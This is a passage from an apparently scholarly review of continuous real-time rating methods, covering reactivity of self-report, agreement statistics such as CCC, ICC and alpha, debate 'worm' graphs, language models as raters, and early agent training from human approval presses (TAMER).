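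Dropping levels also discards information that many studies need. *The Ambiguous World of Emotion Representation* (2019) notes that ordinal labels have an order but no distance between them. If a record keeps only the direction of each change, pain that goes from 2 to 3 and back looks the same as pain that goes from 7 to 9 and back, and steady pain of 1 looks the same as steady pain of 8. A doctor cannot tell from such a record which patient needs help, and a researcher cannot add up the pain of a procedure or find its peak. An agent that learned from such ratings would have trouble telling a good situation from a bad one that was improving.

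One compromise, used in *Emotions as Ambiguity-aware Ordinal Representations*, is to take the rate of change, which keeps both the size and direction of each movement. This removes a constant error in level, but a dial that sticks at 60 and then jumps to 50 still produces a sudden change that the viewer did not feel.

Researchers can also recover levels by asking for comparisons, though this takes a lot of work. Booth and Narayanan had online workers rate the violence in five Hollywood films continuously, in clips of about ten minutes. The workers rated almost every film as highly violent at some point, despite instructions to reserve the top of the scale for extreme violence. The average trace of *The Peanut Butter Falcon* appeared to swing between the two ends of the scale, although the review service Common Sense Media rated it in the middle of the five for violence.

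Booth and Narayanan then used the directions in the traces to find passages of steady violence, and asked other workers which of two passages was less violent. They used 20,000 of these comparisons to place the passages from all five films on one scale. Each film's peak violence on this scale correlated at 0.95 with Common Sense Media's ratings, compared with 0.15 for the peak of the average trace. With only five films, moving one or two in the ranking would change these correlations a lot.

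However, the levels came from the comparisons and could not have come from the directions alone. The resulting scale also has no fixed meaning, so a value of 0.7 on it can't be compared with 0.7 in another study. Booth and Narayanan suggest including reference passages whose ratings are already known. A rater who has seen an agreed example of extreme violence can judge against that example, not only against the last dial position.

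## Whether rating an experience changes it

Rating a feeling may change the feeling itself, in addition to the errors that lag and a sticking dial add to the record. A viewer who has to report how sad a film makes her may become less sad, because she is watching herself instead of the film, or sadder, because she keeps checking how sad she is. Psychologists use the term reactivity for this and for changes in how much attention people pay to the event, how they judge it afterwards, and what they do next. Any of these effects could happen without the others. A patient who gives a pain score every minute might hurt more from thinking about the pain, take in less of what the doctor says, remember the procedure as worse, or refuse the next one.

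### Why a trace can't reveal the effect of making it

A trace alone can't show whether rating changed the experience, because it records only what a viewer reports while rating. A reading of 60 during a scene could mean that she would have felt 60 anyway, or that she would have felt 70 if rating hadn't distracted her. A trace that falls during the session doesn't show that rating changed the experience either, since the film may be getting duller or the viewer may be tired of the task.

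Reliable ratings don't show whether rating changes the experience, because everyone in the sample is rating. Vanden Abeele and MacLachlan (1994), in *Process Tracing of Emotional Responses to TV Ads*, found that the warmth monitor, the pencil-and-paper method described earlier, measures warmth reliably. But it would be just as reliable if drawing the line reduced every viewer's warmth by a fifth.

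Random assignment gets round this. Let *Y*(1) be a person's result on some measure if they rate, and *Y*(0) the same person's result if they don't. The effect of rating on that person is

*Y*(1) − *Y*(0)

and nobody can observe both halves of it. But if a coin toss decides who rates, the two groups are alike on average in everything else, so the difference between their means estimates the average effect.

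Researchers need a measure that the group that doesn't rate can also provide. They can use memory questions to test attention, a single overall judgement to test later evaluation, and a real choice to test behaviour. The feeling itself is the hardest to test, because asking the non-rating group how they feel makes them raters too. Researchers can use sensors instead, but turning a dial moves the hand and may itself affect heart rate or sweating. A third group could turn the dial to track something irrelevant, such as the brightness of the picture's border, to separate the effect of moving from the effect of judging.

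It is cheaper to have the same people rate some clips and only watch others, but then the order matters. *Public Opinion, Thinly Sliced and Served Hot* (Mitchell, 2015) quotes a 1987 review in which John Baggaley reported that viewers almost always gave advertisements better ratings at the start of a test sequence than later. Half the viewers should therefore start with a rated clip and half with an unrated one. Even so, someone who has just spent ten minutes rating may keep rating in her head during the unrated clips.

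Small effects also need a lot of people. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of *d* standard deviations at the usual 5 per cent significance level, each group needs roughly

*n* = 16 / *d*²

people. That is 64 per group for a difference of half a standard deviation, 400 for a fifth, and about 4,400 for 0.06. A laboratory study with thirty people that finds no effect has ruled out only a large one.

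### Effects on the feeling

Most of the evidence on whether rating a feeling changes it comes from questionnaires and phone prompts, not dials. Stone, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *Intensive, Repeated Self-Report Measures*, distinguish a change in the state from a change in how people report it. Researchers need an objective measure of the state to tell the two apart, and there usually isn't one for pain or sadness.

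In a pattern called initial elevation, people report higher levels of a feeling early in a study than later, for no apparent reason. It appeared in four studies of negative moods and other internal states, with small to medium effects, though some other evidence goes against it. Answering might calm people down, or their early answers might be exaggerated. Either could also explain a dial session in which reported distress starts high and then settles. People can also change how they interpret a question. Within a single sitting, people filling in an anxiety questionnaire came to set a higher threshold for calling themselves anxious.

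Randomized studies provide firmer evidence. *Reducing bias in trials due to reactions to measurement* reports that people who completed questionnaires about the consequences of illness went on to report more anxiety than people who hadn't. The questionnaires changed what people reported, though not necessarily how anxious they felt. But the frightening content of the questions may have mattered more than the act of answering them, and a dial labelled "amusement" has no such content.

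Patients often believe that rating affects them. In *Electronic diary assessment of pain-related variables* (2005), 71 people with chronic jaw pain made diary entries three times a day for about two weeks, and 73 per cent said afterwards that the assessment had affected them in some way. This is weak evidence that the diary changed their pain, because people can't easily know how much they would have hurt without it, and "affected" could mean only that they noticed the pain is worse in the evenings.

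Practice might make people better at rating their feelings. *Measurement reactivity in ambulatory assessment* concerns studies that prompt people repeatedly during daily life. It reports that emotional clarity, meaning how well people understand their own feelings, increased over time. If that also happens with dials, the later part of a long trace could be more accurate than the earlier part, and a researcher would have trouble telling whether a change in the ratings came from better reporting or different feelings.

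A concurrent rating may also come too soon. Dudzik and Broekens (2023), in *A Valid Self-Report is Never Late, Nor is it Early*, draw on theories in which an emotion builds through a series of evaluations. A person first registers that something sudden or relevant has happened, then works out what it means for their goals, and only later how it fits with social norms. Someone who has to report before these evaluations are finished gives an incomplete answer, and the request may interrupt the process.

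A dial is less exposed to this than a single prompt, because the rater can revise. Suppose a debater makes a joke that seems witty at first and cruel two seconds later. A viewer can turn her dial up and then down. But by the time she turns it down, the debater is on another sentence, and a standard correction for lag may match the drop to the wrong sentence. Dudzik and Broekens give no measurements of how long such revision takes. They expect it to end quickly for many simple events, so the concern applies mostly to material that people need to think about.

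### Effects on attention

Psychologists have long studied divided attention by giving people two tasks at once. *Does narrative drive dynamic attention to a prolonged stimulus?* explains that this dual-task method assumes people have limited attention, so the more the main task demands, the worse they do on the other one. Researchers can use slow responses on the second task as a sign that a story has gripped the viewer.

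Rating a film while watching it is a second task, which may take attention from the film, but the film also takes attention from the rating. The viewer is then most likely to forget the dial during the scenes that affect her most, which are usually the ones the researcher cares about. Dual-task experiments use such lapses to measure how much attention the main task takes, but in a rating trace they are errors.

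Researchers can check whether viewers are paying attention to a film without asking them anything. According to *Attentional state, not trait, predicts test performance in video-based learning*, attentive viewers' brain activity follows that of other viewers more closely, and how closely it does so predicts how much they remember. Heart rate and skin conductance show a similar but weaker pattern. If rating is distracting, these signals should match less closely among raters than among people who just watch.

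Stuldreher, van Erp and Brouwer (2023), in *Robustness of Physiological Synchrony in Wearable Electrodermal Activity and Heart Rate*, ran a similar test, although their second task was not a rating. Thirty people wearing sensors watched six films of about ten minutes each. A red counter appeared in the middle of the screen every two to ten seconds. Viewers had to press the space bar as fast as they could when they saw it during alternate films, and ignore it during the others. After each film, they answered ten questions about the story.

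The button task made no detectable difference. Viewers' heart rates were as closely aligned when they were pressing as when they weren't (*p* = 0.98), and any difference in skin conductance was well within chance (*p* = 0.70). Roughly 150 heart-rate and 160 skin-conductance recordings remained after recording failures. By the formula above, a comparison of that size has an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of about 0.45 standard deviations. The detectable difference is probably larger than that, because each viewer contributed several recordings, which are not independent. The study therefore makes a large loss of attention unlikely, but it could easily have missed a small or moderate one.

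The counter also appeared in both conditions. A red number in the middle of a film is distracting whether or not the viewer has to press a key, so the comparison measures only the added distraction of responding. Unlike pressing a key at a signal, using a dial requires viewers to think about their feelings, which might make it harder. But it might instead be easier, because viewers decide when to move the dial.

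An older objection is that rating redirects attention instead of using it up. Mitchell recounts that the philosopher Theodor Adorno, who worked on Lazarsfeld's radio project from 1938 to 1941, disliked the Program Analyzer because it treated music like food, to be judged by taste without using the intellect. Mitchell extends this to election debates, where he thinks dials teach people that they can judge an argument almost as soon as they hear it. A voter with a dial could then follow every word but ask "do I like this?" when she would otherwise have asked "is this true?"

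This is plausible, but Mitchell's evidence is indirect. He cites an experiment in which people under time pressure were more likely to mistake an object for a gun when a Black suspect was holding it. Dial users have no deadline and can leave the dial alone while they think. A more relevant experiment would ask raters and non-raters to reconstruct a candidate's argument afterwards and find the gap in it.

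### Effects on the later judgement

People rated their experience throughout both the hospital study behind the peak-end rule and the cold-water experiment, so neither study can show how people judge a painful experience they weren't asked to rate as it happened.

The ratings could have influenced the later judgement in either direction. A patient who said "eight" at the worst moment could recall that number when the doctor asks about the whole procedure, which would strengthen the link between the peak and the overall judgement. Alternatively, being asked for a number twenty times might remind a patient how long the procedure lasted, so that she gives its length more weight.

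Comparing the average judgement of raters and non-raters could miss both effects, since rating might change how people weigh the parts of an experience without making the total better or worse. It is more informative to fit the same equation in each group:

overall judgement = *a* + *b* × peak + *c* × end + *e* × duration

and compare the weights *b*, *c* and *e*. The unrated group has no trace from which to take a peak, so the experimenter has to use the stimulus, such as the highest and last temperature of a hot plate. That rules out colonoscopies, where nobody controls the pain. Weights are also harder to estimate than averages, so a study that found no difference between them would need many people to be convincing.

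### Effects on later behaviour

The largest body of randomized evidence concerns what people do after answering questions. *Asking questions changes health-related behavior* (Miles, Rodrigues and colleagues, 2020) combined 43 trials with more than 104,000 participants, in which some people answered questions on topics such as drinking, exercise or cancer screening and others did not. Those who answered later behaved slightly more healthily, by 0.06 standard deviations (95 per cent confidence interval 0.02 to 0.09). If 50 per cent of people who were not asked questions went for screening, an effect of this size would mean that about 53 per cent of those who were asked went.

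An earlier analysis of 116 tests, *The Impact of Asking Intention or Self-Prediction Questions on Subsequent Behavior* (Wood, Conner and colleagues, 2015), found a larger effect of 0.24, which would move the same 50 per cent to about 61. It covered only questions about what people intended or expected to do, so the two figures aren't directly comparable. But part of the gap probably comes from the quality of the studies. In the analysis by Miles and colleagues, the 37 trials without a published plan gave an effect of 0.09, while the six that had registered their plans in advance, with 59,053 participants, gave −0.02 (−0.07 to 0.04).

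This null result is much more informative than the one from the button task. It makes an average improvement above 0.04, or about two percentage points in the screening example, unlikely. The effect could still be bigger in particular settings, because results varied across the six trials more than chance would explain. Across all the trials, the effect was also larger for students (0.14) than for other people (0.05), and students are the most likely to rate films in a laboratory.

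A questionnaire about screening isn't much like a dial, though, because it covers something people might do next, whereas people use a dial to rate a feeling hundreds of times. Step counters are a closer comparison because they measure continuously. *Reducing bias in trials due to reactions to measurement* reports that they lead people to walk more, particularly when people can read the count. Some rating tools, such as RankTrace, also show raters their own trace. A rater who sees a long flat line may feel that she ought to change her rating.

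### When viewers see other people's ratings

During debates, broadcasters sometimes show a dial group's average rating as an on-screen line, called the worm in Britain. In 2008, about 9.2 million CNN viewers saw the reactions of 25 undecided voters in Columbus, Ohio, according to SMU's *When Your Political Opinion Isn't Yours Alone*. Any influence the line has on viewers at home is separate from reactivity, because those viewers are not rating anything.

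Colin Davis, Jeffrey Bowers and Amina Memon tested the worm's effect on viewers during a live broadcast of a 2010 British election debate. They added a worm that they controlled to the broadcast that 150 participants were watching. Most participants didn't realize the worm was fake, but it influenced who they thought had won, whom they preferred as prime minister and how they intended to vote. Davis, Bowers and Memon concluded that broadcasters should stop showing the worm during debates. The blog post *yet another distortion of democracy* (2011) reproduces their summary.

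Earlier experiments had found the same thing with recordings. In *Social Influence on Political Judgments*, Fein, Goethals and Kugler (2007) showed people the 1984 debate between Ronald Reagan and Walter Mondale, together with a graph of what were supposedly their fellow participants' reactions. According to Mitchell's figures, people who saw a graph favouring Reagan rated his performance more than 15 points above Mondale's, and people who saw one favouring Mondale rated Reagan's more than 20 points below Mondale's, a swing of about 36 points between the two groups. In other experiments, Fein and colleagues got large shifts by cutting the audience's reaction to one-liners out of the recording, or by having accomplices react in the room.

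The 36-point swing combines the effects of two graphs that heavily favoured opposite candidates. A real worm changes with what the candidates say and seldom favours one of them so consistently, so its influence is probably smaller. Barbara Wolf's 2010 experiment, which Mitchell also describes, suggests another limit. Wolf showed 100 Germans an Austrian debate with invented graphs, and the graphs influenced what viewers thought other people believed more than they influenced viewers' own choice of winner.

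Dan Schill and Rita Kirk, who helped CNN introduce the graphs, objected that the early experiments used students, who might rely on the graph because they had little interest in the debate. Mitchell replies that the British and German experiments used members of the general public, and the British one used a live debate in the viewers' own country. That answers the objection fairly well. The graph's influence is more troubling because the dial groups are small and millions of people watch the result. If individual ratings have a standard deviation of 20 points, the average of 25 voters will typically be about 4 points away from the average of the voters they represent.

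People who are meant to rate independently should not see anyone else's ratings until they have finished.

### What the remedies cost

Cued recall, the method that Park and colleagues used, does not disturb the original experience, but people give their ratings while viewing the event a second time. In *Emotional valence sensing using a wearable facial EMG device*, participants watched a series of film clips while sensors recorded their physical responses, and gave one overall rating after each. After all the clips were over, they watched them again, now knowing how each ended, and rated how positive or negative their experience had been. Stuldreher and colleagues cite evidence that viewers respond less similarly to one another the second time they see a story, which suggests that they are less absorbed. A low rating of a frightening scene could therefore reflect either an accurate memory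 of the first viewing or boredom during the second.

Memory adds its own errors, because people tend to recall their feelings in a way that suits what they believe now, but the delay also gives them time to work out what they felt. Dudzik and Broekens recommend that researchers record how long after the event each rating was made, and that they combine concurrent and later reports when the material is complex. But a person who rates live and then again from a recording may remember the first set of ratings. Randomly assigning people to one method or the other, with sensors on everyone during the first viewing, gives a cleaner comparison. A difference in the sensor data then points to reactivity, while a difference only in the ratings may come from memory, repetition or the way people report.

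The evidence is mixed on whether asking people less often disturbs them less. *The effects of assessment intensity on participant burden, compliance, within-person variance* describes an experiment that varied how often people got prompts in daily life. People who got more prompts found the study more burdensome, but they answered as large a share of the prompts and their moods varied no more or less. The gain in emotional clarity described above didn't depend on the number of prompts either. These prompts came hours apart, however. A prompt during a film interrupts the story at a moment the viewer did not choose, so a prompt every minute could be more disruptive than a dial.

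A researcher can spread the prompts over many viewers and ask each for only one rating, at a random moment, so that no viewer is disturbed before giving it. But getting ten ratings for every minute of a 90-minute film takes 900 viewers, and the method produces a curve for the group but no individual traces.

Simpler devices, such as a single scale or a pair of buttons, should leave more attention for the event, but they record less detail about the feeling. People still have to look inward to use them, which may be the more disruptive part. Practice might help, but it is hard to tell when it has. Stone and colleagues present data from 706 American adults whose time to answer a prompt fell by 32 per cent over a week. They may have become fluent at answering or stopped caring. In another study, the share of suspiciously fast answers rose from 3 to 8 per cent over 49 prompts.

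The safest way to keep rating from affecting an outcome is to measure that outcome in people who never rated. One group uses the dial while another watches without rating and then takes the memory test, makes the choice or gives the overall judgement. This takes about twice as many people, and the researcher can no longer compare a person's trace with that person's later behaviour. The cold-water experiment depended on such a comparison, between each student's trace and the same student's choice. The trace also still comes from people who were rating. To find out whether their experience was typical, the researcher has to take some of the same measurements, such as heart rate or memory, in both groups.

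## How far raters agree and how their traces are combined

Researchers usually merge the traces of several raters into a single line, as broadcasters do with the worm. The less the raters agree, the less reliable that line is.

Researchers can check agreement by comparing ratings of the same film from different people, ratings from one person's first and second viewings, or ratings with an external measure, such as the true brightness of a green screen. These checks can give different results. For example, a rater who turns up the "amusement" dial whenever the music gets loud will be very consistent from one viewing to the next, even though the ratings measure volume instead of amusement.

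There is little evidence about second viewings. *Reliability and Validity of RTR Measurement Device* (Papastefanou, 2013) describes an experiment in which people rated videos twice, a week apart. The two sets of ratings had an average correlation of 0.53, but people rated their feelings the first time and the videos' usefulness the second, so the figure reflects both inconsistency and the change of question. Even with the same question, the two ratings could differ and both be accurate, because a second viewing is a different experience.

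Disagreement between people is just as ambiguous. It may be error, because someone was slow or bored, or two people may have felt different things. Party supporters watching a debate usually react more warmly to their own candidate, and if an answer delights half of them and annoys the rest, an average of 50 matches nobody's reaction. Park and colleagues point out that low agreement between a speaker and a conversation partner can correctly reflect a difference in what the two perceived. A difference is probably real if the disagreement has a pattern, such as following party loyalty or recurring among the same people in the same places on a second viewing.

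### The main statistics

The Pearson correlation, *r*, measures how closely two traces rise and fall in proportion. It is their covariance divided by the product of their standard deviations, and it ignores differences in level and range. The concordance correlation coefficient, or CCC, penalises both:

CCC = 2*rσ*ₓ*σ*ᵧ / (*σ*ₓ² + *σ*ᵧ² + (*μ*ₓ − *μ*ᵧ)²)

where *μ* is a trace's mean and *σ* its standard deviation. Suppose one viewer's dial goes 40, 50, 60 and another's goes 60, 70, 80. The shapes are identical, so *r* = 1. Each trace has a variance of 66.7 and the means are 20 apart, so the CCC is 133.3 / (133.3 + 400) = 0.25. A third viewer who goes 45, 50, 55 has the same mean as the first but half the range, and the CCC between those two is 0.8.

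*EmoBed* (2019) reports that a series of emotion-recognition competitions recommended the CCC, and argues that both the trend and the absolute values matter. That is reasonable if the absolute values are meaningful, but the evidence on sticking dials and starting positions gives some reason to doubt that they are.

The intraclass correlation, or ICC, handles any number of raters. It divides the variation in the ratings into real differences between moments (*M*), differences in the raters' general level (*R*) and everything left over (*E*). The ICC is the share that comes from the moments, but *Counting on Consensus* (2026) explains that it has several versions, and they can differ enormously. Take *M* = *R* = *E* = 100 and ten raters:

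| Version | Formula | Value |
|---|---|---|
| One rater, absolute agreement | *M* / (*M* + *R* + *E*) | 0.33 |
| One rater, consistency | *M* / (*M* + *E*) | 0.50 |
| Average of ten, absolute agreement | *M* / (*M* + (*R* + *E*)/10) | 0.83 |
| Average of ten, consistency | *M* / (*M* + *E*/10) | 0.91 |

All four describe the same ratings. The last is also Cronbach's alpha, a statistic that many studies of continuous ratings report. If *k* raters use the same range and any two of them correlate at *ρ* on average, alpha is

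*kρ* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*ρ*)

so it rises with the number of raters even if they agree no better. An alpha of 0.74 requires an average correlation of 0.49 with three raters, but only 0.22 with ten.

### Why smooth traces exaggerate certainty

A dial's position is usually close to where it was a second ago, so neighbouring samples are nearly copies of each other. The lag-one autocorrelation measures this by correlating a trace with itself shifted by one sample. For two traces of *n* samples with lag-one autocorrelations *a* and *b*, the number of independent samples that would carry as much information about their correlation is roughly

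*n*(1 − *ab*) / (1 + *ab*)

A ten-minute trace sampled once a second has 600 samples. If both traces have an autocorrelation of 0.95, the formula gives 600 × 0.0975 / 1.9025, or about 31 independent samples. Two unrelated traces this smooth would have a correlation beyond ±0.35 about one time in twenty. Treating all 600 samples as independent would put that limit at ±0.08, and many chance correlations would be counted as significant.

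Sampling faster doesn't help. Taking four samples a second yields 2,400 samples, but the lag-one autocorrelation rises to about 0.987 and the formula still gives 31. The formula assumes that autocorrelation fades by the same proportion at every step, which is optimistic for traces that drift slowly over a whole session.

Researchers can reduce the problem by working with blocks of time instead of single samples. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (*Brain-Aligned Multimodal LLMs for Social and Emotional Understanding of Cartoon Movies*, 2026) tested whether ratings of a film could predict viewers' brain activity. They kept each 16-second block whole when they split the data into training and test sets. Otherwise, a test sample could have had a near-duplicate one second away in the training data.

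### Agreement in televised debates

Maier, Maurer and colleagues (2007), in *Reliability and Validity of Real-Time Response Measurement*, compared two groups who rated the same debate from the 2002 German election campaign, one with dials and the other with push buttons. Maier (2013), in *Assessing reception and individual responses to media messages*, reports that the groups' combined ratings correlated at 0.39 over the whole debate and up to 0.69 in key passages. Maier takes this as a sign that both devices are reliable. Papastefanou, who gives the overall correlation as 0.38, considers it low to moderate.

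Some of the shortfall probably comes from comparing a dial, which holds its last value, with buttons, which record nothing between presses. For the video "Don't Eat Meat", *The “MediaLiveTracker”* (2012) reports a correlation of 0.76 between average ratings from dials and sliders, but only 0.42 between those from dials and buttons. The 2002 result may therefore reflect the difference between the devices more than unreliable raters.

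Waldvogel, Wagschal and colleagues (2021), in *Validität und Reliabilität virtualisierter RTR-Messungen*, avoided this difficulty by giving everyone the same buttons in a web application, which people used at home during three debates before German state elections in 2017. They randomly split each debate's viewers into halves, smoothed each half's combined ratings over five seconds and correlated the two smoothed traces. They repeated this 1,000 times and also calculated Cronbach's alpha.

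| Debate | Viewers | Average time between a viewer's presses | Median correlation between halves | Alpha |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schleswig-Holstein | 262 | 16 s | 0.68 | 0.91–0.96 |
| North Rhine-Westphalia | 269 | 10 s | 0.71 | 0.90–0.95 |
| Lower Saxony | 173 | 38 s | 0.32 | 0.92–0.96 |

The Lower Saxony line depended heavily on who happened to be in the sample, yet its alpha was as high as the others because Waldvogel and colleagues calculated alpha across the candidates' speaking turns, not across viewers. Calculated this way, alpha measures whether people who pressed "positive" often during one turn also did so during the others. A loyal supporter who approves of everything her candidate says contributes to a high alpha, but her trace can't show which answers worked. Having many turns also inflates alpha. With 42 turns, an average correlation of 0.087 between them is enough for an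 alpha of 0.8. Waldvogel and colleagues acknowledge that their high values might mean the ratings responded little to what was happening in the debate.

The correlations between halves also imply that individual viewers' ratings had very little in common. By the formula for alpha, two groups of about 134 people correlate at 0.71 if any two viewers correlate at only about 0.02. This estimate is rough because some viewers pressed far more often than others and opposing partisans lower the correlation. But it explains why it is risky to rely on a debate line from a few dozen people, at least when they press buttons only every ten seconds or so. Lower Saxony's viewers pressed even less often, perhaps partly because they had to rate the moderators as well as the candidates.

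The evidence on validity looks stronger. In all three debates, viewers' ratings strongly predicted how well they later thought each candidate had done, with standardised coefficients of 0.74 to 0.87 after allowing for their earlier opinions. For the 2002 results, however, Papastefanou notes that the ratings predicted viewers' choice of winner in only one of the two groups once the analysis included party allegiance.

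These tests are lenient, because the same person gives both the ratings and the verdict and may remember one when giving the other. They also use only a viewer's total for the whole debate, so someone who pressed the right buttons at the wrong moments would still pass.

### Agreement about emotions

Emotion researchers usually have far fewer raters, who work more carefully. *Multimodal Fusion with Pre-trained Models for Psychotherapy Outcome Prediction from Emotional Dynamics* (2026) reports average alphas of 0.74 for how positive therapy sessions were and 0.73 for arousal. Raters used a mouse wheel and could pause the recording and correct earlier entries. Their ratings counted only after training had brought the group to an alpha of 0.70, so 0.74 is a level of agreement that trained and supervised raters can reach.

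Agreement also depends on what raters are asked to judge. In *Appraisal Dimensions Generalise Better than Emotion Labels for Cross-Age Affect Recognition* (2026), the average correlation between raters within a sequence was 0.57 for whether events helped a person reach their goals, 0.45 for arousal and 0.38 for novelty. This agreement may be no worse than in the therapy figures, even though the numbers are lower, because an average correlation of 0.45 between five raters would give an alpha of 0.80. Over whole sessions, the correlations fell to 0.48, 0.43 and 0.29, perhaps because raters used the scale differently from one sequence to the next.

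Raters may agree more easily on when something happened than on how strong it was. *Multimodal Temporal Modeling for Continuous Group Emotion Recognition in Multi-party Dialogues* (2026) shows five raters placing the most positive moments of a group discussion at similar times, but this is one example from 36 discussions.

### Combining the traces

The simplest way to combine traces is to average all the ratings at each moment. If raters' errors are independent, the random error in the average shrinks with the square root of the number of raters, so an average of 25 raters has a fifth of the random error of one. Averaging does not remove errors that all raters share, and it hides real disagreement. If the raters fall into known groups, such as supporters of two parties, it is better to plot a separate average for each group.

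Plain averaging also gives more influence to people who make large movements. Many researchers therefore rescale each trace first, usually by subtracting the rater's mean and dividing by the rater's standard deviation. Rescaling significantly improved agreement in *Investigating Affect Mining Techniques for Annotation Sample Selection* (2025), where people used sliders to give one rating per speech clip. But it treats all differences in range as differences in how people use the scale. After rescaling, a viewer who was bored throughout and kept the dial between 49 and 51 has the same spread as one who moved it between 20 and 80, so tiny wobbles count as much as strong reactions. When measuring agreement, Park and colleagues subtracted only each rater's most common value, which removes differences in baseline but keeps the size of the changes.

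Another approach is to give more weight to raters who agree with the rest. Huang and colleagues correlated each rater's trace with the average of everyone else's and dropped the lowest 20 per cent, which left 28 of 34 raters for one question and 34 of 42 for another. This removes inattentive raters, along with attentive ones who saw the film differently. It also inflates any agreement figure calculated afterwards.

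A neural network can learn the weights instead, but it needs a training target. *Learning Annotation Consensus for Continuous Emotion Recognition* (2025) uses ratings of what seven people felt during film excerpts as the input and ratings of the emotion the film was meant to produce as the target. With this target, the rating of a viewer unmoved by a sad scene counts as an error, so the method makes sense for describing films but not viewers.

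None of these methods deals with timing. Suppose a joke deserves 80 for two seconds in a scene that otherwise deserves 50, and three raters report it perfectly but 1, 3 and 5 seconds late. Only one dial is at 80 at any moment, so the average never rises above

(80 + 50 + 50) / 3 = 60

A 30-point peak lasting two seconds has become a 10-point bump lasting six. The average over the whole scene is still correct, but anyone looking for the funniest moment could easily miss it. The distortion is much smaller for a longer event. If the scene deserved 80 for twenty seconds, all three dials would be at 80 together for sixteen of them.

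Shifting each trace back by that rater's estimated lag restores the peak. If a rater's lag varies, researchers can use dynamic time warping, which stretches and compresses parts of a trace until it matches another as closely as possible. But warping can also line up unrelated bumps and so create agreement that wasn't there. Neither method can correct errors in a trace's level, like those in the green-screen test.

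The triplet method that Mundnich and colleagues tried on the same green-screen videos avoids both lag and differences in scale use, because workers compare frames instead of placing them on a scale. The analysis assumes that a worker picks frame *j* over frame *k* as closer to frame *i* with probability

1 / (1 + exp(−(*D*ᵢₖ − *D*ᵢⱼ)))

where *D* is the squared distance between two frames on the unknown scale, whose units set how sharply workers can tell frames apart. Close calls are therefore near 50:50 and obvious ones near certain. A computer then finds the value for each frame that best fits all the answers. Nobody has to average anything, because the answers from all the workers go into one pool.

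About 12 per cent of individual answers were wrong in task A and 18 per cent in task B, but each second of task A appeared in roughly 530 comparisons, so the errors largely cancelled out. Using half the answers would have lowered the correlation only from 0.975 to 0.973.

Cost is a bigger obstacle, since Task A's 47,000 answers cost about $940 for less than four and a half minutes of video. The number of answers needed grows slightly faster than the number of frames, so at the same density a two-hour film would take about two million answers and cost $40,000. The researcher also has to decide which end of the scale is "more", because distances are the same in both directions. For emotions, pooling the answers assumes that everyone has the same scale in mind. If people feel differently about a scene, their answers contradict each other and the method treats the contradiction as noise.

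Majority votes on whether a trace rose or fell also remove differences in scale use and take much less work, but they have the drawbacks of direction-only records described earlier.

### Language models as raters

A language model that accepts images can rate a film much more cheaply than a human panel. Melhart and colleagues gave several models pairs of consecutive frames, three seconds apart, from 20 of the shooter games described earlier, and asked whether engagement had risen or fallen. The best model, GPT-4o with a few worked examples, had an average F1 score of 0.60 when judged against the majority of the human raters. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of a model's labels that are right with the share of true cases it finds, here averaged over rises and falls.

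A baseline that always chose the more common answer scored 0.37, but comparing the models with it makes them look better than they were, because it scores zero on the label it never uses. A coin toss would score close to 0.5. Performance varied greatly between games, from near chance to 0.89 for one model on one game. The models had no sound and saw only still frames, so they could easily miss what made a moment tense.

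Huang and colleagues compared whole traces from people and models. People moved a joystick while watching three cartoons, rating either how positive they felt or how strongly the characters' mental states came across. Three models with 8 to 12 billion parameters rated individual frames, also without sound. Their average correlation with the human traces was 0.43 for positive feeling and 0.27 for mental states. The researchers chose the time shift that gave each model its best match, which slightly inflates these figures but raised no correlation by more than 0.09. Giving the models descriptions of the preceding 8 to 12 seconds often helped two of them.

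Individual results from this study are very uncertain. One cartoon lasts 3.3 minutes, and if its traces are as smooth as those in the earlier example, it provides only about ten independent samples. With so few samples, unrelated traces could reach a correlation of 0.6 by chance. The three models' best-fit correlations for positive feeling in that cartoon were all below that level, between 0.39 and 0.55.

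The models generally agreed more with one another than with people. Averaging several models would therefore reduce their individual errors but leave the errors they share, so their agreement isn't a reliable sign of accuracy. Two of the models also gave higher ratings than people did. *Multimodal Large Language Models as Synthetic Participants in Video-Based Studies* (Shrestha, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) instead found ratings that were too low and too close to the middle of the scale when models gave overall ratings of short videos in place of 673 human participants. Rescaling can correct a general bias like this once some human ratings are available, but it can't correct a model whose ratings change at the wrong scenes.

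GPT-4o dates from 2024 and the models in the cartoon study are small, so these results are weak evidence about the strongest models of late 2026. A fair test of those models would also need a human benchmark, because nobody's trace matches the group average perfectly. A correlation of 0.43 might be poor or about as good as a typical viewer's. Researchers can find out by correlating each person's trace with the average of everyone else's, as Huang and colleagues did to screen their raters.

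## How agents have been trained on continuous human feedback

In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent learns by trial and error. At each step it observes its surroundings, takes an action and receives a number called a reward. It tries to maximise its return, the sum of its rewards over an episode, often with later rewards given less weight. In many tasks the only reward comes at the end, when the agent reaches a goal, and it then has to work out which of several hundred earlier steps helped it get there. A person who rates the agent while it works could instead provide a dense reward, with a value at every or nearly every step.

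Most of the experiments below date from before 2025 and used small agents that started with little or no skill, so how fast those agents learned is mainly of historical interest. The findings about how people rate a learner that keeps changing are probably less dated. The methods differ mostly in their assumptions about how people rate such a learner.

### Choosing the action the trainer is likely to approve

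*Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement* (Knox and Stone, 2009) introduced TAMER ("Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement"). The trainer watches the agent and presses one key to approve and another to disapprove, much as listeners did with the Program Analyzer. The agent uses these presses to learn a function *Ĥ*(*s*, *a*), which predicts how much approval action *a* will earn in state *s*. It then takes the action with the highest predicted approval.

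A TAMER agent considers only the approval it expects for its next move, whereas an ordinary reinforcement learner also adds up the rewards it expects to earn later. Knox and Stone argue that the trainer has already thought about where a move will lead, so each press is a complete judgment of that move. If the trainer presses nothing, the agent learns nothing from that step, because the trainer may have looked away or may be satisfied.

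In a fast task, several steps go by before a press arrives. Knox and Stone therefore spread each press over recent steps according to *f*, an assumed distribution of the trainer's delay. A step that began *b* seconds before the press and ended *e* seconds before it gets a credit of

∫ *f*(*x*) d*x*, taken from *e* to *b*

which is the probability that the trainer was responding to that step. In one of their tasks, steps lasted about 0.15 seconds and they treated all delays between 0.2 and 0.6 seconds as equally likely. If a press arrives just as a step ends, that step gets no credit, the one before it gets 0.25, and the two before that get 0.375 each. The agent compares the press with its prediction for this weighted mixture and adjusts *Ĥ* to reduce the error.

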